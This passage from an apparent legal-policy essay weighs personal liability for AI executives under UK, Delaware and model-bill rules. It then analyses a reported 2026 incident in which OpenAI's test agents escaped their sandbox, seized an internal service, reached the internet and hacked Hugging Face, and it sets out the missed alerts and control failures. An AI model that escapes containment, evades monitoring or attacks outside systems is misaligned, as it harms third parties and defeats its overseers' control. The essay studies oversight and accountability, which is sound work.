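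The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made a company guilty of fraud, bribery or another economic crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within the scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing, or making decisions about, the whole or a substantial part of the business. The government's Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 proposed extending this rule to all crimes, and Slabe, writing in August 2026, treats the extended rule as the general position in English law.

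This rule can make a company liable for a crime its manager committed, whereas section 37 can make a manager liable for a crime the company committed. Suppose the head of research at a British AI company orders an agent to steal a competitor's data. She has committed a crime under ordinary hacking law, and the new test makes it much easier to convict her employer as well, but it doesn't increase her own liability. It might even reduce her chance of prosecution, because the prosecutor must prove that she committed the crime but can choose to charge only the company, which has more money.

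The test also doesn't help when an AI agent acts without instructions. Slabe notes that an AI system is neither an employee nor a senior manager, so there may be no human crime to attribute to the company. He bases his proposed offence on a different part of the 2023 act, which makes a large organisation guilty of failing to prevent fraud unless it had reasonable procedures in place.

### Strict liability, and who counts as the developer

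The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has a model bill for American states that would make developers liable regardless of fault. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis) declares frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity, a category in which courts have traditionally made people pay for harm however careful they were. A developer would owe damages if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or destroyed more than $1 billion of property. It could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted unexpectedly.

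If several developers contributed to a model, each could be liable for the full amount, and they would then have to divide it among themselves. A developer that published a model's weights, the numbers that let others run and modify it, would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes. The state attorney general could also seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, though this limit would not apply to harm to critical infrastructure.

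If the company itself were liable, victims wouldn't have to find out which employee made which mistake. The company would also have a reason to look for dangers that no regulator had thought of, which is the effect Tsetis wants from personal liability. But a catastrophe could easily cost more than a developer's assets and insurance, and beyond that point a larger potential bill doesn't make the company more careful.

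The model bill may also apply to individuals. Its definition of a frontier AI developer includes any "person" that controls such a developer through "day-to-day managerial authority" over the development, training, evaluation or release of models. It exempts passive investors, and individual board members who don't exercise that authority. The drafters probably had parent companies in mind, but the bill doesn't limit "person" to companies, so the definition could also cover a chief executive who approves every release.

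On that reading, the chief executive would be strictly liable for the whole cost of a catastrophe, even if they had taken reasonable care. No other proposal here is nearly as harsh on an individual. It would be a poor way to make executives careful, because a diligent one would owe as much as a reckless one, and it would add little to the victims' compensation. A state that adopts the bill should specify whether it covers managers.

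### What Delaware lets a company pay

Personal liability deters executives only if they expect to bear some of the cost. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law gives companies broad freedom to protect their executives from that cost.

Under section 145 of the state's General Corporation Law, a company may pay an officer's legal costs, settlements, civil judgments and criminal fines in a case brought by an outsider, including the government. The officer must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct served the company's interests, or at least didn't oppose them. In a criminal case, the officer must also have had no reasonable cause to believe the conduct was unlawful. A conviction does not by itself rule out payment.

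When the company sues an officer, or shareholders sue on its behalf, the company may pay only the officer's legal costs, not the damages or a settlement. Petrin notes that harm from AI can lead to such claims, so a penalty on the company can eventually reach its managers. Delaware also lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages to the company or its shareholders for carelessness. Since 2022, a charter can also excuse senior officers, but only from shareholders' direct claims. It can't excuse bad faith or a knowing breach of the law, and it doesn't block claims by the government or injured outsiders.

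Companies can also buy insurance for their directors and officers, even to cover sums that the companies couldn't lawfully pay on their behalf. Policies commonly exclude deliberate crimes once a final court ruling has established them, and some states don't allow insurance for criminal fines.

Indemnification therefore weakens some kinds of personal liability much more than others. An executive who knows that a system is dangerous and hides it from regulators, as in Tsetis's example, would struggle to show good faith, and the company might have to refuse to pay. An executive in Park's position, who trusted a vice-president to deal with the rats, might well have the fine reimbursed. Fines for negligence are the easiest for a company to reimburse, even though negligence rules are the most useful for making executives ask questions.

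Congress could prevent this by forbidding reimbursement, as the FCA does for its fines in Britain. The Future of Life Institute's model bill has a clause against indemnification, but it only stops developers from making outsiders, such as business customers, cover the developers' liability. Developers could still indemnify their own managers. A 12-year ban from working in the industry would be harder to offset, since an insurer could not serve it in the executive's place.

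### Would able people refuse the job?

Opponents of personal liability also worry that it will drive good people away from safety posts. A talented engineer can earn a great deal in AI research without risking prosecution, so a safety post that could lead to prison may attract only people who are desperate, reckless or very well insured. Those who accept may produce paperwork to protect themselves, which is also a risk under Britain's regime for senior managers.

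There is little evidence that personal liability would drive executives away. American laboratories fill their Responsible Official posts, but given the enforcement record, the officials may not expect to be fined. Tsetis says that personal liability didn't stop him from building a large business, though a founder with a big stake in the company has unusually good reasons to stay.

Whether personal liability drives people away probably depends on which job carries it. A chief executive with billions of dollars in shares is unlikely to resign over a possible fine, but a salaried safety lead might well refuse a job that makes them liable for a release that somebody else schedules. Congress could reduce this risk by attaching liability to the power to approve or stop a release, and by accepting reasonable steps as a defence, as British financial law does. A safety lead who had advised against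 a release in writing would then have little to fear, while the executive who approved it would have to justify the decision.

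## How pathogen-style duties would have applied to the 2026 Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The New York Times later reported that two employees had warned executives about the tests months earlier, and that the tests went ahead anyway. Like the broken cabinet at Kettle Creek, this case involved a containment fault, a written warning and a deadline. There is enough public information to work out roughly what each of the three pathogen regimes would have required, and on which day.

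### What OpenAI knew before the hack

The tests measured how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the models from the internet, and left out some of the safeguards used in its public products to see the models' full ability. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams, carried out most of what followed.

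OpenAI's August technical report shows that the trouble began well before July. In May, agents started leaving each other notes on an internal software service, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both around that time. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), agents also hijacked Hugging Face user accounts that month. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking this to the later intrusion.

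On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the internal service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders took it offline and blocked the routes they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, looking for the answers to their test.

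Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI staff found evidence connecting their agents to the attack. They told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident".

OpenAI's chronology lists no notice to a government agency before that announcement. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California's SB 53 did not cover the hack, and Scott Wiener, the law's sponsor, called this a mistake. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

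### The warnings and the people who received them

Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprints part of the New York Times report. The two employees emailed top executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The Times saw the messages, but its statement that OpenAI then added no security measures is based on what the employees said.

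The published accounts don't identify who wrote the reply. According to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions. They said that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. These statements don't establish that any of the three saw the emails or approved the tests that led to the hack. A spokesman said that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026).

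OpenAI's technical report attributes the advice of 27 June to on-call staff, and its chronology does not identify who approved the restart on 7 July. In the report, OpenAI promises, among other reforms, to "clarify decision rights" over matters such as pausing a test or approving its return. The company evidently thinks its staff did not know clearly enough who could make these decisions.

### Lawsuits against the company

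In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). A public interest law group sued the company in September. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes the group's claim that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) and sued it on 16 November. He wants a judge to declare the company a public nuisance and order it to change its practices and give up the profits they produced (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI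 for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Bonta told reporters that "the people who create and operate these machines" must accept responsibility (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*), but the complaint so far names no executive. The defendants are two OpenAI organisations and 100 unnamed "Does", placeholders that let the state add others later.

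State attorneys general can sue an executive even when no law places duties on a named individual. Florida's attorney general sued both Altman and OpenAI (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*), but that case concerns harm to ChatGPT users and predates the hack. Altman declined an invitation to the Senate hearing on rogue agents in September. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before, according to Roll Call.

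### With an American-style official

None of the pathogen laws covers AI models, so applying them to OpenAI requires assuming that a similar American law had listed models with strong hacking abilities, that OpenAI was registered under it to work with them, and that the sandbox counted as a containment laboratory.

OpenAI would have needed an approved Responsible Official before it started work. The FBI would also have checked everyone with access to the research model and the executives in charge of those people. If the employees described the executives' roles correctly, the FBI would have checked Brockman and Stuckey. The checks would probably have made no difference, because nothing published suggests that a disloyal employee played any part in the hack.

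The reporting rules would have mattered much more, but someone would first have had to define "release." AI companies use the word to mean publishing a model, while laboratories use it to mean an escape. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, which the company had kept for internal research. As far as anyone has reported, the model's files also stayed on OpenAI's computers, and only its actions reached other companies. A workable law would cover any agent that acts outside its sandbox, much as a needlestick inside a laboratory counts as a release.

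On that definition, the American deadlines would have worked out as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Fact: what happened at OpenAI | Supposition: what the rule would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents reach the internet | Immediate report, then a written one within seven days |
| 27 June | Staff traced an alert to a hacking test and let it continue | Immediate report, then a written one by 4 July |
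| 5 July | Responders found agents in control of an internal service | Immediate report, a written one by 12 July, and a review of the safety plans |
| 20 July | Staff linked their agents to the Hugging Face attack | Immediate report, then a written one by 27 July |

The regulator would have had about six weeks between the first report and 8 July, when agents reached the internet again. It could have halted the hacking tests without stopping OpenAI's other research. But it might equally have sent a letter and waited, as the Inspector General did at Dugway.

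All the reports would also have gone to one official. A team at OpenAI saw the notes between agents in May, and responders found them again in June, but incident-response leaders did not understand their significance even after the discovery on 5 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Fortune (2026) adds that the same model had escaped from sandboxes in other tests, on dates OpenAI did not give. Even an official with no power to stop anything could have compared these reports.

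It is doubtful whether the official could have stopped the test. The best chance would have come at the start, when OpenAI would have needed the official to apply for permission to work with the research model. Once the registration covered the model, the official would have had only a general authority to act for the company. On 27 June, that authority might have been enough to pause one test for a weekend, but executives who had already told staff that the tests must move quickly might have restarted it on Monday.

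### With Canada's two roles

Canadian law would have split the work between a biological safety officer and the licence holder, which would have been OpenAI itself.

Making a pathogen more dangerous requires written notice to the safety officer. Training a model with strong hacking skills to be more persistent is a fair equivalent, so she would have heard about the research model early. She would then have inspected the test environment and could have demanded the researchers' records. If the two employees were right that monitoring was poor, an inspection should have found the problem.

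The employees' emails were much like the written report that a safety officer would have had to give the licence holder about an uncorrected breach. If one of the employees had been the safety officer, sending her email would have fulfilled that duty, and the executives could have given the same answer. No Canadian rule would have required anyone to forward either message to the minister.

OpenAI, as licence holder, would have had to report to the minister when agents reached the internet in late May, since a Canadian licence holder must report a pathogen that escapes from its facility. The Canadian rule might not have required a report on 27 June, though the American rule would have. The activity that responders found that day was inside OpenAI's network, and Canadian law requires a report of an accident inside a laboratory only if it may have caused disease. A lawyer for the company could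 have argued that no outsider had come to harm.

Canada's pathogen rules, applied to AI, would have worked better after the hack because a minister could have ordered the safety officer to hand over her records, including her file of unanswered warnings. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered California's subpoenas with public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

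The executive who answered the emails could also have faced prosecution for acquiescing in the company's offence. A prosecutor would have had to show that the poor monitoring broke a licence condition, and the executive could have pleaded due diligence.

### With a British licence holder

Under British pathogen rules, the duties would have fallen on OpenAI alone, and its competent adviser would have answered to the company. To charge an executive, a prosecutor would have needed something like section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act, which applies when a company commits an offence with an executive's consent or connivance, or through the executive's neglect.

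The company's offence would have to be established first. If the law had required OpenAI to do everything reasonably practicable to contain its agents, exposing people to a risk would have been enough, as in the Science Museum case. The offence could therefore have been complete by June. OpenAI would have struggled to show that it could have done no more. It cut off the test environment's network access on 20 July and said that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", which suggests that stricter controls were possible earlier but would have slowed research. OpenAI also acknowledged in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe.

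OpenAI could reply that stricter controls look obvious only in hindsight, because its agents got out through a flaw that nobody had known about and that it therefore couldn't have fixed. This is a good defence of its conduct in May, but a weaker defence of its decision to restart the tests on 7 July, two days after it discovered that agents had taken control of one of its systems.

No public evidence shows that any director knew agents were attacking Hugging Face. But if the offence was testing without adequate monitoring, consent would depend on what the director knew about the monitoring. An executive who read employees' claims that it was inadequate, believed them and told staff to carry on might have consented, while one who investigated and reasonably concluded that the employees were mistaken would not have. The full emails might settle the question, but only summaries are public.

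Neglect would have been easier to prove, because a prosecutor could ask what a director in that position should have found out. Altman's reported distance from security matters would not automatically have protected him, since a director can't rely on ignorance he arranged. But a chief executive may reasonably delegate security to a qualified colleague, so his liability would have depended on whether any warning reached him. The on-call staff were probably too junior for section 37 to apply, but they could still have faced a charge of carelessness as employees.

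But the British rules would not have told anyone at OpenAI in May that the tests were his or her personal responsibility.

### How an AI developer differs from a laboratory

Software is harder to inventory than vials because it is easy to copy. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that everything using the research model and its close relatives was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. A Responsible Official who certified the inventory between those dates would have unknowingly signed a false statement. An AI official should therefore spend less time counting copies and more time controlling who can run them. Software incidents can be easier to reconstruct, however, because software leaves logs. OpenAI could trace many of its agents' actions to the minute, whereas a laboratory may never learn how a bacterium reached a technician.

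The American rule that the official must be within reasonable distance of the laboratory would also need changing, because an official with the right access could halt an AI test from home. Availability matters more than distance. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends, including the Independence Day weekend, and the attack itself lasted from Saturday to Monday by OpenAI's UTC timestamps. An official who worked office hours and had no deputy would have been off duty for all of these alerts and most of the attack.

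Standards are a harder problem. Biosafety manuals specify the cabinet and airflow a given virus needs, and inspectors check against the same manuals. There is no equally settled rule for containing a model that can discover unknown flaws in its own container. OpenAI described its test environment as "highly isolated" on the day it announced that agents had escaped from it. Even SB 53's less demanding rules remain unsettled a year after the law passed, and Ziosi expects California's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere. A duty to "ensure compliance" means little until someone writes the requirements. Simple rules could come first, such as stopping a test whenever an agent leaves its sandbox. That rule would have applied on 27 June, and following it would not require anyone to understand how the agent got out.

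The United States has about 230 laboratories registered for select agents but only a handful of frontier developers, so an AI regulator could know every responsible official personally and visit each month. It could also pass warnings between developers. Anthropic had reported before the Hugging Face hack that one of its models had escaped from a sandbox, and Google and Meta have disclosed similar incidents since. But an official who fell out with one developer would have few other places to work, and a regulator might hesitate to halt research worth billions of dollars. That hesitation may be excessive, since OpenAI itself stopped all work on the research model on 25 July.

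The official would also work for unusually powerful people. A university's biosafety manager can sometimes appeal a dean's decision to a president who has no stake in the experiment. At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the president, Greg Brockman, are both co-founders. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reports that in August 2026 Brockman told the chief revenue officer that her time at the company was ending, eight months after she started. Nothing suggests that this was related to safety, but if a founder can remove a chief revenue officer so quickly, a safety official would need some legal protection.

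Outsiders also find it hard to judge why safety staff leave. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned and criticised the company publicly. It also mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. That allegation may be accurate, and a regulator could check it if OpenAI had to give its reasons for dismissals, as American pathogen laboratories do.

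### Would the official have taken the blame?

If OpenAI had had a named official in July, it could have dismissed that person and told the attorneys general that it had dealt with the problem. The executives who wanted the tests finished quickly would have kept their jobs. The official might even have made the 27 June mistake, perhaps after hearing for months that the schedule came first. On this view, requiring a founder-run company to name a responsible official mainly gives the founders someone to blame.

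This is a good objection to copying the American rule unchanged, because under that rule officials can be at fault for decisions they could not prevent. It is a weaker objection to naming officials in general, because a law can give them as much power as responsibility.

Such a law could let the official halt any test without asking permission, and let an executive overrule the halt only in a signed decision that gives reasons and is copied to the regulator the same day. The official would be accountable for failing to halt a test when a reasonable person in the post would have done so, and the executive would be accountable for restarting it. The company would have to tell the regulator before dismissing the official, and could not pay the executive's fines.

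Under these rules, the official would have had to decide on 27 June whether to stop the test, with the reports from May already on file. If the official had let it run, a tribunal could have asked whether that was reasonable, judging only by what was known that Saturday. After the discovery on 5 July, the official would very likely have halted the tests, and an executive would have had to sign to restart them on 7 July against the official's advice. An executive who was willing to email two employees that the tests must move quickly might have hesitated to sign the same statement for a regulator.

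The law could not ensure that the official would use the power to halt a test. Someone with valuable shares in the company, or friends on the team waiting for results, might never use it. That official would deserve some of the blame, and so would not be a scapegoat. Leaving the post out of the law does not protect junior staff either. OpenAI had no such statutory official in July, and its technical report connects only the staff who happened to be on call with the decision to let the test continue.
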